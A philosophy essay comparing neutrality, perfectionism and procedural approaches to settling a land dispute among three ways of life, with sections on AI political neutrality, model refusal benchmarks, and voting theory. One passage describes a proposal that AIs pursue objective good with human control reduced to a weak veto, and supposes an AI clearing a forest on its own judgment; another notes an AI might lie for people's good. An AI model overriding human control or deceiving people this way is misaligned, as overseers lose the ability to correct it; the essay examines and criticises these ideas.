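Privatization is one of several ways a state can achieve neutrality of treatment. The state stays out of people's pursuits as far as possible and lets them use their rights and money as they like. Examples include separating church from state and letting the market decide which sports equipment shops sell. In the land dispute, the arbiter could give each person ten hectares and let people trade.

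Patten calls it generic entanglement when the state provides things that are useful in almost every way of life. A city fire brigade that protects a synagogue is helping a religion, but it gives the same protection to everybody else. Schools and hospitals are less pure examples, because nearly everyone values what they do, though not everyone values all of it.

Which services are generic depends on who lives there. A fire brigade would suit the hedonists and the observant, who both have buildings to protect. The preservationists have no buildings and may regard a forest fire started by lightning as part of the nature they want left alone. If the brigade puts it out, the arbiter has sided with the other two groups.

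Evenhandedness means helping each way of life separately. If a local government builds a skateboard park, it also does its best to provide skating rinks, swimming pools and squash courts. This approach suits the three groups better, since the arbiter could license a resort, help to build a place of worship and pay wardens to look after a reserve. It also gives the arbiter the most to decide, because a resort licence and a warden's salary are different kinds of help and the arbiter has to judge when they are equal.

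### What counts as an equal input?

Lister imagines a philanthropist choosing how much to give to two school associations for extracurricular activities. One school is in a rich neighbourhood and can easily raise money itself, while the other is in a poor neighbourhood and can't. Giving them the same amount might not treat them as equals, even though equal sums look like the obvious case of equal treatment. Lister concludes that we need a theory of justice to decide which equalities matter.

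Patten accepts this and says he already has one in the background. He assumes that people have their basic liberties and a fair share of resources, and asks for equal treatment of their conceptions of the good on top of that. This deals with the schools, because the poor neighbourhood hasn't yet received its fair share. It doesn't settle what equal treatment means when one conception has many more followers than another.

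In language policy, Patten thinks the state should spend the same amount per speaker, so a language with twice as many speakers gets twice as much money. Helder De Schutter proposed instead that the state offer the same services in each language. He joked that by Patten's rule the Slovenian name outside the European Parliament should be covered up 99.5 per cent of the time, since only 0.5 per cent of the EU's population speaks Slovenian. Patten replies that the name can stay up as long as the Slovenian speakers' share of the money covers it. The two rules give different results only when a small number of speakers makes a service expensive. A primary school costs about the same per pupil in either language once there are enough pupils, but a university for a tiny minority, such as the German speakers of Belgium, would be very expensive.

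Denise Réaume prefers to look at effects. She would presume that everyone should be equally able to live by their own conception of the good, unless this burdens other people too much. Patten tests this on *Hobby Lobby*, a US Supreme Court case about employers who had religious objections to paying for contraception in their workers' health insurance. Justice Alito suggested that the government could pay instead. The cost to each taxpayer would be tiny, so Réaume's approach seems to favour excusing the employers. Patten thinks the employers would be escaping their fair share of a common burden, however little this adds to what everyone else pays.

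These disagreements correspond fairly well to the three rules for dividing the land. Patten's approach matches equal land per person, and De Schutter's is closest to equal land per group. Réaume's tends towards equal satisfaction, at least until the burdens become too great.

Patten writes that neutrality of treatment "stands or falls" with resourcism, the broader view that fairness should be judged by people's shares of resources, and he acknowledges that some readers will reject that view. Welfarists judge fairness by how well people's lives go. Hedonists would get 600 square kilometres under Patten's rule, compared with 405 under the rule that equalises satisfaction, even though they might be expected to side with the welfarists.

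### Where one way of life ends

To treat rival conceptions of the good equally, the arbiter also has to know how many there are. The observant include two schools that disagree about irrigation on the day of rest. If the arbiter divides the land equally among groups and counts these schools separately, each of the four groups gets 225 square kilometres, so the observant get 450 in total instead of 300. Allocating land per person avoids this problem, because a group gains nothing by splitting.

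However, the arbiter can't work out which people are rivals by counting them. De Vries (2020), in *Against hands-on neutrality*, follows an earlier critic in pointing out a hidden assumption in Patten's examples. When the town builds a skateboard park, swimmers and squash players are the ones who should get something comparable, and nobody suggests a concert hall or a mosque. But a resident who cares about music has lost as much tax money as one who cares about squash, and now has to pay for the squash courts as well.

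If the town drops the assumption, the cost of compensation grows quickly. De Vries imagines a town of 25,000 with a park that costs $360,000 and 1,000 active skateboarders, or $360 per skateboarder. Spending the same on each of the 14,000 residents who do other sports would cost $5.04 million. Including people who do no sport would add $3.24 million, even after leaving out 1,000 neo-Nazis, who have no claim. Compensation would then total 23 times the price of the park. Charging each skateboarder $360 would be much cheaper, but a town that built the park to get teenagers exercising would not want to do that.

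Patten limits how much compensation is required by exempting policies that are needed to secure basic justice. De Vries replies that this exempts most of what states do. Sports facilities promote health, and courts can't function without using a language that many people speak. Neutrality of treatment applies to fewer policies as more of them count as necessary for justice.

The two also disagree about what to do when there isn't enough money for everyone. De Vries describes parents who can no longer afford a car and buy bicycles for their triplets. One child has always wanted a bicycle, but the other two dislike cycling. The parents can afford to compensate only one of those two, and De Vries thinks they should compensate neither, because the child left out would have a justified complaint. Patten rejects the same reasoning about languages. He thinks it is no fairer to recognise only the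 majority's language than to recognise the majority's and a few others. He considers it a reasonable default to choose between minorities by their size, economic need and geographic concentration, but he thinks this can't explain why Indigenous peoples have such strong claims. He therefore argues that a state may put national minorities ahead of immigrants when it can't afford to give every group the same language rights.

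Both may be right about their own case. The parents have no reason to prefer one disappointed child to the other, while a state may have good reasons to choose a language with a million speakers over one with 300. When a state has no public reason to prefer either of two policies, De Vries recommends a lottery weighted by the number of people who want each.

### Eight approximations for AI

Fisher and colleagues apply to AI systems the idea that neutrality comes in degrees. Of their eight techniques for approximating neutrality, four concern a single answer, three concern a system's behaviour as a whole, and one concerns all the systems people use. In their notation, *M* is a system, *x* is what the user asks, and *M*(*x*) is the answer. The table simplifies some of the symbols.

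| Technique | Formal definition | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal (single answer) | *M*(*x*) = ∅: the answer is empty | The user gets no help |
| Avoidance (single answer) | dist(*M*(*x*), *y\**) > *k*: the answer differs in meaning from a direct answer *y\** by more than a set amount *k* | It can confuse the user or hint at a view |
| Reasonable pluralism (single answer) | *M*(*x*) = {*y*₁, …, *y*ₘ}: the answer gives all *m* reasonable views | Someone must decide what is reasonable; answers are long and can make weak views look strong |
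| Output transparency (single answer) | *M*(*x*) = {*y*ᵢ, *b*(*i*)}: an answer with bias *i* comes with a description of that bias | The biased content can still do harm |
| Uniform neutrality (whole system) | *M*(*x*, *K*) ≈ *M*(*x*, *L*): the answer stays much the same when details about the user or topic change from *K* to *L* | It can't tailor answers to the user |
| Reflective neutrality (whole system) | For every user *U*ⱼ, use *M*ⱼ: each user gets a system that shares their bias | It can entrench what people already think |
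| System transparency (whole system) | *M*ᵢ, *B*(*i*): the developer publishes a description of the system's bias | Users who know about a bias may still be swayed by it |
| Neutrality through diversity (all systems) | Var(*M*₁(*x*), …, *M*ₙ(*x*)) > *k*: answers vary between systems by more than a set amount *k* | Users face contradictory answers, and unsafe systems may spread |

Fisher and colleagues rate each technique on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and user control. None does well on all five, but uniform neutrality comes closest, failing only on user control.

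Uniform neutrality is also the technique most like Patten's equal treatment, but it is weaker. An AI would fully satisfy uniform neutrality even if it told the hedonists, the observant and the preservationists alike that the hedonists should have all 900 square kilometres. Reflective neutrality might suit an adviser, since each group could have an AI that shared its outlook. It would not help an arbiter, who has only one piece of land to divide.

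The formula for diversity measures only how far apart the systems are, so a market can pass the test while leaving out half of the political spectrum. On a scale of political views from −10 on the left to 10 on the right, three systems at −4, 0 and 4 have a variance of about 10.7. Three systems at −10, −6 and −2 have the same variance, although all three are on the left. Fisher and colleagues clearly want something better than this, since they complain that most current models lean liberal.

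For system transparency, they suggest a "political nutrition label" that would show a system's leanings on several dimensions and possible sources of bias, such as its training data. They recognise that deciding what goes on the label is itself political. For example, a government could require the label to show how strongly a model supports the current leader.

### How four models answered in early 2025

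Fisher and colleagues also tested which techniques language models were already using. The test included 44 questions about voting from official US websites, 48 questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and 30 seriously harmful political requests. The researchers decided in advance that the best response was a direct answer to the voting and human rights questions and a refusal of the harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of responses that met these criteria. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and their developers have since replaced them.

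| Model | Answered directly on voting | Answered directly on human rights | Refused harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.6 | 64.6 | 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93.2 | 8.3 | 93.3 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 90.9 | 64.6 | 70 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 90.9 | 20.8 | 16.7 |

The researchers also asked the models for opinions on 150 contested political questions, each worded in 20 ways, and wanted the answers to present all reasonable views. GPT-4o did so in 99.3 per cent of its answers, while Llama took a side in 8.1 per cent and R1 in 20.8 per cent. Fisher and colleagues concluded that GPT-4o came closest to what they wanted, but they had used GPT-4o to classify all the responses, including its own. Two people checked a sample of 15 responses per dataset, with 75 per cent agreement.

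R1's record on harmful requests is less alarming than it looks in the table. R1 engaged with only five of the 30 requests, and in two thirds of its responses it avoided the question without openly refusing.

The human rights results depend on the researchers' judgement about which topics are open to debate. Claude presented several views in 68.8 per cent of its answers about rights, and R1 did so in 77.1 per cent. The researchers would have wanted this on gun control, but they counted it against the models here because they had already decided that human rights, unlike gun control, do not have several commonly debated views. They call these choices subjective. Most people would agree with their example of slavery as a question with little or no debate. But an observant family whose religious law lets only sons inherit the farm would probably say that equal rights are open to debate, and might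 find Claude's answers fairer than GPT-4o's.

### An answer that both sides call fair

Jonathan Stray, a senior scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, would leave more of the judging to the people who disagree. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) starts from evidence that talking to a chatbot can change how people say they will vote. Stray doesn't think AI should be trained to have no influence, because an AI that never changed anyone's mind would have to hide good arguments, or even lie. Accuracy isn't enough either, because an AI can mislead people by choosing which true facts to mention.

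Stray proposes that on a controversial question, an AI should by default give the answer with "maximum equal approval", meaning that the same percentage of people on each side approve of it and that this percentage is as high as possible. People approve of an answer if they say yes to the question "does it fairly represent your view, among others?", even if it isn't the answer they wanted. Stray took the idea from Wikipedia, whose policy is to describe disputes in a way that all the major participants can accept as accurate. Developers couldn't survey people about every answer, but they could train a model to predict how each side would respond.

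Suppose an AI has two possible answers to a question about the disputed land. The first is approved by 70 per cent of the hedonists and 70 per cent of the observant, and the second by 90 per cent of the hedonists and 60 per cent of the observant. Under Stray's rule, the AI gives the first answer because the two groups approve of it equally. If there are 6,000 hedonists and 2,000 observant, 5,600 people approve of the first answer and 6,600 approve of the second. The rule therefore results in 1,000 fewer approvals, but it prevents the larger group from getting an answer written mostly for its benefit.

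Taken literally, the rule can also make both sides less happy. An answer that 80 per cent of one side and 78 per cent of the other call fair would lose to an answer with 70 per cent from each. It would be better to first discard any answer that another beats on both sides, and then choose the one with the most even approval from the rest. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, propose a new definition of AI neutrality and test it with 7,434 participants, who made 208,152 evaluations of AI responses, or 28 each on average.

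Stray writes that AI systems can't and shouldn't be value-free, and he bases his standard of equal approval on the equal dignity of the people who hold opposing opinions. So his neutrality is downstream too, but it equalises an effect, the approval each side gives. An AI that gave each side the same number of words would be treating them equally in something like Patten's sense. Under Stray's rule, a side with an unfamiliar view might get twice as many words, because that view needs more explanation before its members feel that the answer represents them.

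### The third camp

Nobody has yet asked the preservationists about the answer with 70 per cent approval. It might explain the cases for a resort and a religious settlement well but mention the forest only as a source of timber. Suppose 5 per cent of the preservationists, 50 out of 1,000, think it fair, and half of each of the three groups would approve a different answer. The answer with 70 per cent wins if the arbiter counts only the resort and settlement groups. Once the arbiter also counts the preservationists, approval of that answer is badly unequal, so the one with 50 per cent wins.

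Stray calls choosing the groups perhaps the most challenging part of his proposal. He would include positions that many people hold or that affect many people, and he suggests that in practice it may be possible to consider only three to five groups. Software can help find these groups by looking for clusters in people's opinions. But small groups may not show up as clusters, and somebody could fill the training data with false evidence that a fringe view is popular.

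Stray's example of a fringe view is that the earth is flat. He wouldn't normally want an AI to hedge about the shape of the earth, but if the user believes it is flat, he thinks the AI should include the best arguments for that view, in the hope that the better arguments on the other side will win. If an important policy depended on the question, perhaps everyone should hear both cases. So whether a group counts as a side can depend on who is asking and what is at stake, and the AI has to decide this before a survey can measure whether its answer is neutral.

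A group can also gain by being hard to please. On some subjects, most people will call even a careful account biased. Stray thinks an answer about the war in Gaza might get only 20 per cent approval from each side. If the observant agreed to call every answer unfair until it gave their case more space, an AI that followed the rule would have to keep rewriting its answer in their favour or settle for one that the hedonists disliked just as much.

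Approving of an answer is also different from approving of a verdict. All three groups might agree that the arbiter had described their views fairly and still disagree as much as ever about who should get the land. An arbiter could still use Stray's test on the reasons it publishes, since people may find it easier to accept a loss if the judge has understood their case. It would have more trouble consulting everyone with an interest in the result. The forest may have a claim of its own, as the preservationists believe, but it cannot answer a survey, and the preservationists can say only whether an answer fairly represents their concern for it.

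## Perfectionists: judge openly by what is good

Perfectionists think an authority may promote ways of life because they are good and discourage others because they are bad, even when its subjects disagree about which are which. If untouched nature is worth having whether or not anybody cares about it, a perfectionist arbiter can weigh that directly and say so in its ruling, without surveying anyone about the forest. Steven Wall, who defends perfectionism, describes two versions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Some perfectionists follow Aristotle in asking what it takes to develop human nature. Others start from a list of good things, such as friendship, knowledge and the experience of art. On both versions, something can be good for people who neither want it nor enjoy it.

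Perry and Fish argued that neutrality is impossible. Liberal Currents distinguishes this from the claim that neutrality would be unattractive even if a government could achieve it. Perfectionists need only the second claim, so they could keep their position even if someone found a perfectly neutral standard.

### Why give up on neutrality?

Perfectionists think public decisions should favor what is better, just as a librarian with money for one more book buys the better one if she can tell which it is. If one use of a piece of land would give people better lives than another, perfectionists count that as a reason to choose it, and a neutral arbiter has to ignore this reason.

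Richard Arneson says in *Description of Research* that he has always resisted the idea that a society could be just whether or not its members lead genuinely good lives. He says an example from the economist Marc Fleurbaey changed his mind about what justice should measure. Bert, a young man who has had his fair share of opportunities, rides his motorcycle recklessly without insurance and suffers a brain injury. A cheap operation would give him back a normal life. A theory that only guarantees people a fair start gives nobody a duty to pay for it, and Arneson thinks that is plainly wrong.

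The example shows that fair shares are not enough, but it doesn't support perfectionism, because everyone agrees that Bert's injury is bad for him. For that, we need a case where people disagree about what is good. Joseph Raz thought there were many, because valuable ways of life often depend on public support. He warned that strict neutrality "would undermine the chances of survival of many cherished aspects of our culture". For example, one person can't keep an operatic tradition going alone, and the singers may have retired before enough people miss it.

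Perfectionists can also claim to be more candid. Patten excludes conceptions of the good that he considers worthless, and Quong counts people as reasonable only if they accept certain liberal ideals. If judgments like these will affect the verdict anyway, the arbiter might as well state them in the ruling, where the losers can argue with them. But Patten states his values openly too, so candour alone doesn't favour perfectionism.

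### Does any sense of neutrality survive?

Arneson called his essay on neutrality an "autopsy". Anyone who thinks the ideal is dead has to show what is wrong with each version of it. Neutrality of effect is the easiest to dismiss, since hardly anybody defends it. A rule against aiming to promote one conception of the good sounds better, but officials often have mixed or hidden aims. A rule about the reasons they give in public is easier to apply, but it doesn't rule out an established church. Some neutralists therefore combine the two rules, so that the state may neither appeal to a disputed conception of the good nor pursue a neutral end by favouring one conception over another.

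The combined rule is coherent, but we still need a reason to adopt it. One candidate is religious toleration. In *Liberal neutrality on the good*, Arneson describes neutrality as an attempt to generalise it. But perfectionists have their own reasons to tolerate religions. Persecution is cruel, and forced worship does little for someone who doesn't believe, but neither reason counts against giving a grant to a museum.

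Another motive for neutrality is legitimacy. *Justice and human good* (Doppelt and Arneson, 2002) describes the idea that a state may coerce people only on principles they couldn't reasonably reject, which seems to rule out controversial views of the good. Wall replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that this depends on how reasonable people have to be. If they must fit their beliefs to the evidence and keep revising them, many conceptions of the good fail, and the state may disfavour those. If any sincere search for meaning is enough, the rule protects almost everyone, including people who live by astrology, but has little to do with respecting human reason. Wall suspects that no version both respects reason and protects as many views as neutralists want.

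This is a serious problem for anyone who bases neutrality on people's capacity to reason, but less of a problem for someone who respects a neighbour's religion because it is central to her life, however she came to hold it.

### Raz on autonomy

Raz proposed instead a liberalism that favors some conceptions of the good over others. He valued autonomy, by which people shape their own lives through their choices, but he thought it was valuable only when used to pursue good ends. People need an adequate range of worthwhile options, and adding worthless ones doesn't help: "Providing, preserving or protecting bad options does not enable one to enjoy valuable autonomy." A town that closes its only heroin market leaves its residents with as much valuable autonomy as before, provided they still have plenty of good things to do.

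On this view, the state has a duty to make sure good options exist, as well as a duty to leave people alone. Raz still thought the state should coerce people only to prevent harm, including harm to themselves. For everything else, it can use subsidies, taxes and public institutions.

Wall, once Raz's doctoral student, amends this account in *Autonomy and Options*, arguing that some people may need access to options that are immoral in some respects. A promise to be faithful, for instance, means less if nobody has the chance to break it.

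### Tolerating a life because it is good

Because Raz was a value pluralist, he thought an arbiter could judge by what is good without picking one best life and pushing everyone towards it. He thought that there are many good lives, that one person can't combine them all, and that we often can't rank them by reason. A nun and a mother of five, for example, each give up something valuable that the other has, and neither is necessarily making a mistake.

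A pluralist arbiter, having judged that both women live well, will therefore leave them alone. A neutral arbiter would do much the same, but out of a refusal to judge how they live. Wall turns the pluralist's reasoning into a restricted principle of neutrality: when several ideals of the good have followers in a society and reason can't rank them, a state that promotes the good should support them neutrally.

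A perfectionist state still disfavors some ways of life. Rawls imagined a man whose only pleasure was counting blades of grass. A political liberal has no complaint against this man, because he is peaceful and cooperates on fair terms. A perfectionist may think he is wasting his life and refuse to support his pastime with public money. The state may go further with cruel and degrading lives and try to stamp them out.

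Most perfectionists count pleasure as a good but deny that it is the only one. So the arbiter could support the hedonists' resort while rejecting hedonism, and this matters when they ask for more land to produce more pleasure.

### If the judge is wrong about the good

All this assumes that the arbiter knows which lives are good. Wall grants that a particular government may have false beliefs about this, and that governments are bad at directly promoting some goods, such as friendship. But he doesn't think it follows that no government should try to promote the good. Simon Caney pointed out that if governments are too incompetent to promote the good, they may also be too incompetent to enforce justice. This seems right, since a wrongful conviction can take as many years of someone's life as a misguided education.

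Will Kymlicka raised a different objection, that a person's life doesn't go better when others direct it by values that person doesn't endorse. This is convincing about worship but less so about a tax break for visiting museums, since people who had no opinion about art may go for the money and enjoy the visit. It is also weaker against removing a bad option, because people can still choose among the good ones by their own values.

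A perfectionist who takes these problems seriously enough might conclude that a state best promotes the good by never aiming at it. Wall says this could still count as perfectionism, though he thinks little depends on the label. An arbiter could behave neutrally because it distrusts its own judgment, while still believing that some lives are better than others.

Powerful people would want to write the list of goods themselves, so even a competent judge might not get to write it. In *Beyond Neutrality* (1997), George Sher replied that neutrality is neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent the abuse of power, and that legal rights can restrain a perfectionist state too. Any government that provides public services already has enough force and money to oppress people, though neutrality does remove one excuse for doing so.

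People can also sincerely write a list of goods that serves their own interests. Thomas Nagel thought that no egalitarianism could be right if it let haute cuisine, haute couture and exquisite houses disappear because not everyone can have them. People who have never eaten in an expensive restaurant might leave haute cuisine off their list. Even a judge with no stake of its own could have learned its list from people who have one.

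### Does perfectionism treat people as children?

Jonathan Quong objects to perfectionism even when the judge is right about what is good. If the state steers people towards better lives, it presumes that some of them can't form and pursue a good plan for themselves. He thinks this denies their equal moral status. Jeremy Waldron similarly found it manipulative and insulting for a government to deliberately change the costs of people's options.

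Sher answered that every government influences what people want, even unintentionally, so doing it on purpose doesn't reduce their autonomy any further. This addresses the effect on people's choices but not the insult. Deliberate influence can still give people more to complain about, just as a man has more to complain about if his neighbour turns a hose on him than if his neighbour's gutter leaks on him.

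Wall gives a better reply, arguing that people can be wrong about how to live just as they can be wrong about justice, and that a state that enforces a disputed view of justice doesn't thereby treat its opponents as inferior. Arneson says more bluntly that acting on a well-supported belief that someone is incompetent in some respect is never wrongfully disrespectful in itself. Perfectionists add that the state can give people its reasons and invite them to change their minds, which treats them as capable of thinking.

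Martha Nussbaum objects that people's doctrines are so deeply part of their search for meaning that a government that denigrates a doctrine suggests its followers are worth less than other citizens. Her objection applies better to some policies than to others. A resident who prefers football can easily accept the arbiter subsidising a concert hall, but if the arbiter announces that the observant have built their lives around an error, giving its reasons politely won't do much to lessen the insult. Wall notices this difference and suggests that respect may protect only commitments central to people's identities. For the observant, those include most of the commitments that matter in the land dispute.

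### Confucian perfectionism

The observant might also complain that Raz sides with their opponents by prizing autonomy above other goods. They don't believe that the best life is one that people shape by their own choices, because they think God has already laid down how to live. They do disagree with Raz about this, but perfectionists don't have to rank autonomy so highly.

Joseph Chan's Confucian perfectionism starts from very different values. According to Warp, Weft, and Way's *Review of Chan, Confucian Perfectionism*, the Confucian conception of the good holds sagehood as its highest ideal, and its central virtues include benevolence, righteousness and a readiness to defer to authority. Scholars dispute how far Chan abandons autonomy. Chiu (2017) argues in *Democracy without Autonomy* that both the presence and the absence of autonomy are prominent in Chan's theory, though not always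 in the ways he claims.

Chan is a moderate perfectionist, as Mang explains in *Perfectionism, Political Justification, and Confucianism*, and doesn't want a modern state to enforce the whole Confucian doctrine. Moderate perfectionists want officials to rely on separate, widely accepted judgments about what is good in a life, including virtues such as courage and goods such as close relationships. People with different religions and philosophies can accept these judgments, and Chan hopes that relying on them will preserve civility. Jiang Qing, by contrast, bases his politics on a full Confucian moral doctrine.

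Almost any such judgment has exceptions. A hermit may not need friends, and a few musicians may do their best work on hard drugs. In *Liberal Neutrality and Moderate Perfectionism*, Mang (2013) therefore claims only that human relationships contribute to the good life of "most, if not all, people".

Gaus objects that people who all value health can still disagree about whether the pleasure of smoking is worth the risk. Mang replies that we should judge the state's support for good lives as a whole, not policy by policy. If the state funds many valuable pursuits and doesn't force anyone to take them up, a person who gets nothing from a gallery may benefit from a running track. In practice, this looks a lot like Patten's evenhandedness, but Mang's state funds the track because athletics is good for people, while Patten's funds it because the runners value it.

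Tahzib, who is sympathetic to the moderate approach, asks how anyone could show that no reasonable person rejects these judgments. He responds by defining the relevant citizens as people who accept certain ideals of excellence, much as Rawls's citizens accept freedom and equality. This gives perfectionists the same protection from dissent that Quong has, but also his problem with people who fall outside the definition.

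Moderate perfectionism shows that people can be perfectionists without starting from liberal values, but the judgments it takes as agreed settle few disputes. For example, all three groups can accept that friendship is good and still want the same valley.

### What should an AI judge by?

Several writers have recently proposed that AI systems should judge by something other than what people prefer. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue for a non-negotiable minimum, which is that an AI should solve its user's problem competently within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Beyond that minimum, they think it should present a range of reasonable views on trade-offs such as growth against conservation, and adapt to local customs, though it shouldn't help with bribery even where bribery is normal.

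They argue that honesty has to be a firm limit because an AI that judged only by results would learn to lie to people for their own good. It might exaggerate how well a treatment works so that a patient keeps taking it. Any perfectionist judge would face the same temptation.

Kazeev and Phan accept that a great many people would reject parts of what they propose. They cite a survey in which fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that taking a bribe at work is never justifiable. They also count well over two billion adults living in countries where most people reject homosexuality.

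But the floor doesn't settle the second issue. An AI can be accurate, honest and lawful while disapproving of same-sex couples, and 67 countries criminalise same-sex activity. Kazeev and Phan say that lawfulness means predictable, uniform rules rather than obedience to every statute, but officials can apply a cruel law predictably. To protect these couples, the AI would need to add to the floor a view about what is good or just.

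They also answer the charge that the floor is Western. They say each part of it is measured against something other than popular opinion, such as the facts or the results of the AI's advice, but they concede that the choice of benchmarks itself depends on a tradition. They compare the floor to Rawls's primary goods, which are means that help with almost any end, so their standard is less perfectionist than it first appears.

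In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want AI systems to remain safe and also actively support human and ecological flourishing. They compare AI safety research to twentieth-century psychology, which focused mostly on mental illness and only later on what makes a life go well. In their account, research on flourishing covers health, life satisfaction, meaning, character and close relationships.

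The proposal tries to avoid paternalism by letting users and communities decide what a system should pursue on their behalf, and some users could choose a system that only follows instructions. A strict hedonist would say that most items on the list are good only for the pleasure they bring. The observant family, who think revealed law binds everyone, would object to letting people choose their own ends. The proposal also suits an adviser better than an arbiter, because the hedonists and the preservationists have already chosen conflicting goals.

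Bentham's Bulldog would give the AI far more to decide. On this proposal, morally reflective AIs would find out what is objectively good and pursue it or, if nothing is, work out a compromise among reasonable values. Human control over such AIs would be like giving a beginner a veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves.

Bentham's Bulldog expects some people to reject this standard, such as an environmentalist who cares about preserving nature rather than whatever turns out to be best. One answer is a deal in which humans keep the solar system and the AIs direct the resources of distant space. That might work for galaxies, but the three groups have only one valley. Another answer is that the environmentalist ought to care about whatever really is worth caring about, but this helps only if the AI has correctly identified what that is.

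Bentham's Bulldog suggests checking that the AIs are good enough at philosophy by asking professional philosophers whether the AIs outperform the best humans. Sextus would have objected that the philosophers' judgment also needs checking. To guard against power grabs, governments could act only when leading models from several companies agree. This would make it harder for one company to rig the result, but agreement is weaker evidence of truth if the models learned from much the same writing.

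The proposal would also take most important decisions away from human voters. Bentham's Bulldog replies that most future minds will probably be digital and that human control might neglect them. He also suggests that democratic participation may matter only for its results, and Arneson thinks democracy is justified only by its results. Anyone who believes people have a right to govern themselves, even badly, will reject that view.

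### A perfectionist ruling on the land

Suppose a perfectionist arbiter decides that pleasure, a religious community and wild nature are all good, and that reason can't rank them. Under Wall's restricted principle, it must then support all three neutrally. But the principle doesn't specify whether that means equal land per group, equal land per person or equal satisfaction, so the arbiter still has to decide what counts as neutral.

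The arbiter can make progress by asking how much good each extra piece of land would do. Suppose it finds that the forest's wolves need 400 unbroken square kilometres, and that a smaller reserve would be little more than a park. The observant need 200. That leaves 300 for the hedonists, or 5 hectares each instead of the 10 they would get if everyone had an equal share. The preservationists get four times their equal share. The arbiter explains that a living forest is worth more than another 300 square kilometres of resort.

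The hedonists deny this. They think a forest has no value beyond what people and animals feel in it, and 6,000 of them have just lost half their land to a belief they consider false. At least they know which belief it was, so they can argue against it or hire an ecologist to dispute how much land the wolves need. If the wolves turned out to need 600 square kilometres, the hedonists would be left with 100.

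Other perfectionists would rule differently on the same facts. An arbiter who followed Raz would want all three ways of life to survive, so that children in each community had real alternatives, and might require schools in the observant towns to teach about them. A Confucian arbiter might worry more about whether families stay together. Bentham's Bulldog thinks humans may be making a grave mistake by ignoring the suffering of wild animals. An AI that reached this conclusion after long reflection might decide to clear all 400 square kilometres of the preservationists' forest.

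## Procedures in place of a judge's standard

Preservationists who learn that an AI might clear their forest to spare its animals will probably not want anybody to judge their values, and could ask for a procedure instead. The three groups could vote on how to divide the 900 square kilometres, bargain and trade over it, or separate and leave each other alone. Nobody would then have to decide whether a living forest is worth more than a resort.

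People can accept a procedure for different reasons, much as Gaus thought they can accept a moral rule. The hedonists might agree to vote rather than fight because wars are miserable, the observant because their law forbids bloodshed, and the preservationists because armies burn forests. A procedure is also easier on the losers, since being outnumbered in a vote hurts less than being officially told that one's idea of the good life is wrong. And a bargain needs no expert on the good, since each party already knows what it wants.

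### Hearing the other side

The philosopher Stuart Hampshire thought people would never agree on what justice requires, but could still agree on how to conduct a dispute. His Harvard lectures, *Justice Is Conflict* (Hampshire, 1996), start from Plato, who wanted reason to impose harmony on a person's warring passions and on a divided city. Most political philosophers since, including modern liberals, have also sought that harmony. Hampshire instead separates procedural justice, which requires hearing both sides, from substantive justice, which people will always dispute.

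According to The New York Review of Books, he regarded "hear the other side" as a universal feature of political life. Even dictators have to listen to their generals to get anything done. He based the principle's authority on the way people reason. Someone making up her mind weighs the considerations for and against, and a fair hearing is the same process carried out in public. *Justice as Practical Reason* (2005), a blog post that admires the book, calls this answer "suggestive but obscure".

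The dictator example supports less than Hampshire needs. A dictator has a reason to hear people who know something useful, such as how many tanks still work, but no such reason to hear the prisoners. Somebody also has to decide how to divide the speaking time. Each of the three groups could get an hour, or each person could get a minute, in which case the hedonists would speak for 100 hours and the preservationists for less than 17. Even after everyone has spoken, somebody still has to decide how to divide the land.

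### Two voters, two options

A vote does produce a decision, or at least it usually does. Suppose one hedonist and one preservationist have to choose between a resort and a reserve, and they want a voting rule with three properties. It treats voters alike, so the result depends only on which ballots there are and not on who cast them. It treats options alike, so if everyone swaps the names "resort" and "reserve" on their ballots, the winner swaps too. (Voting theorists call this second property neutrality, though it concerns only the options on the ballot.) And it always names exactly one winner. No such rule exists, and the proof takes a few lines:

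1. The hedonist votes for the resort and the preservationist for the reserve. The rule names one winner. Say it is the resort.
2. Now swap the two names on both ballots. Because the rule treats options alike, the winner must now be the reserve.
3. But there is still one ballot for each option, as before. Only the voters have changed places. Because the rule treats voters alike, the winner must still be the resort.

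The last two steps contradict each other, and the same contradiction follows if the first winner is the reserve. *Most Equitable Voting Rules* (Xia 2022) gives a version of this proof and notes that people often treat the result as folklore.

Hervé Moulin worked out exactly when a rule can have all three properties. If *n* voters each rank *m* options, such a rule exists unless *m* is a sum of divisors of *n* greater than 1, with repeats allowed. No such rule exists for the 9,000 people in the land dispute if they have two or more options, because 2 and 3 both divide 9,000 and every whole number above 1 is a sum of twos and threes. With one more voter there would be 9,001, which is a prime number, and a suitable rule would exist for any number of options up to 9,000.

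This shows that the theorem is about perfectly balanced ties. These are rare among thousands of voters, so the difficulty is mostly theoretical there, but it is real for a few groups with one vote each. The table shows how the three groups would rank the three rules for equal shares, with the land each would get in square kilometres. The observant need only 200 but are assumed to prefer 300, because they could trade the surplus.

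| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonists | Land per person (600) | Satisfaction (405) | Land per group (300) |
| Observant | Land per group (300) | Land per person (200) | Satisfaction (90) |
| Preservationists | Satisfaction (405) | Land per group (300) | Land per person (100) |

Every rule comes first once, second once and third once, so the ballots give no reason to prefer any of them. Votes between two rules at a time don't settle the choice either, because land per person beats satisfaction by two groups to one, satisfaction beats land per group, and land per group beats land per person. If the groups vote on two rules and then put the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides the outcome.

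If individuals vote instead of groups, the 6,000 hedonists win, and the voting rule lets them take all 900 square kilometres. Forethought warns more generally that a majority could ban things it cares little about but a minority values highly.

### Breaking the tie

Sometimes a symmetric rule exists but nobody would want to use it. Ozkes and Sanver (2020), in *Anonymous, neutral, and resolute social choice revisited*, report Moulin's stricter condition for rules that never choose an option when everybody prefers another. Such a rule exists only if the number of voters, *n*, has no prime divisor less than or equal to the number of options, *m*. Two voters with three options fail this test. If one ranks them *a*, *b*, *c* and the other *b*, *a*, *c*, then *a* and *b* are in the same position, and a rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike has to pick *c*, which both voters put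 last.

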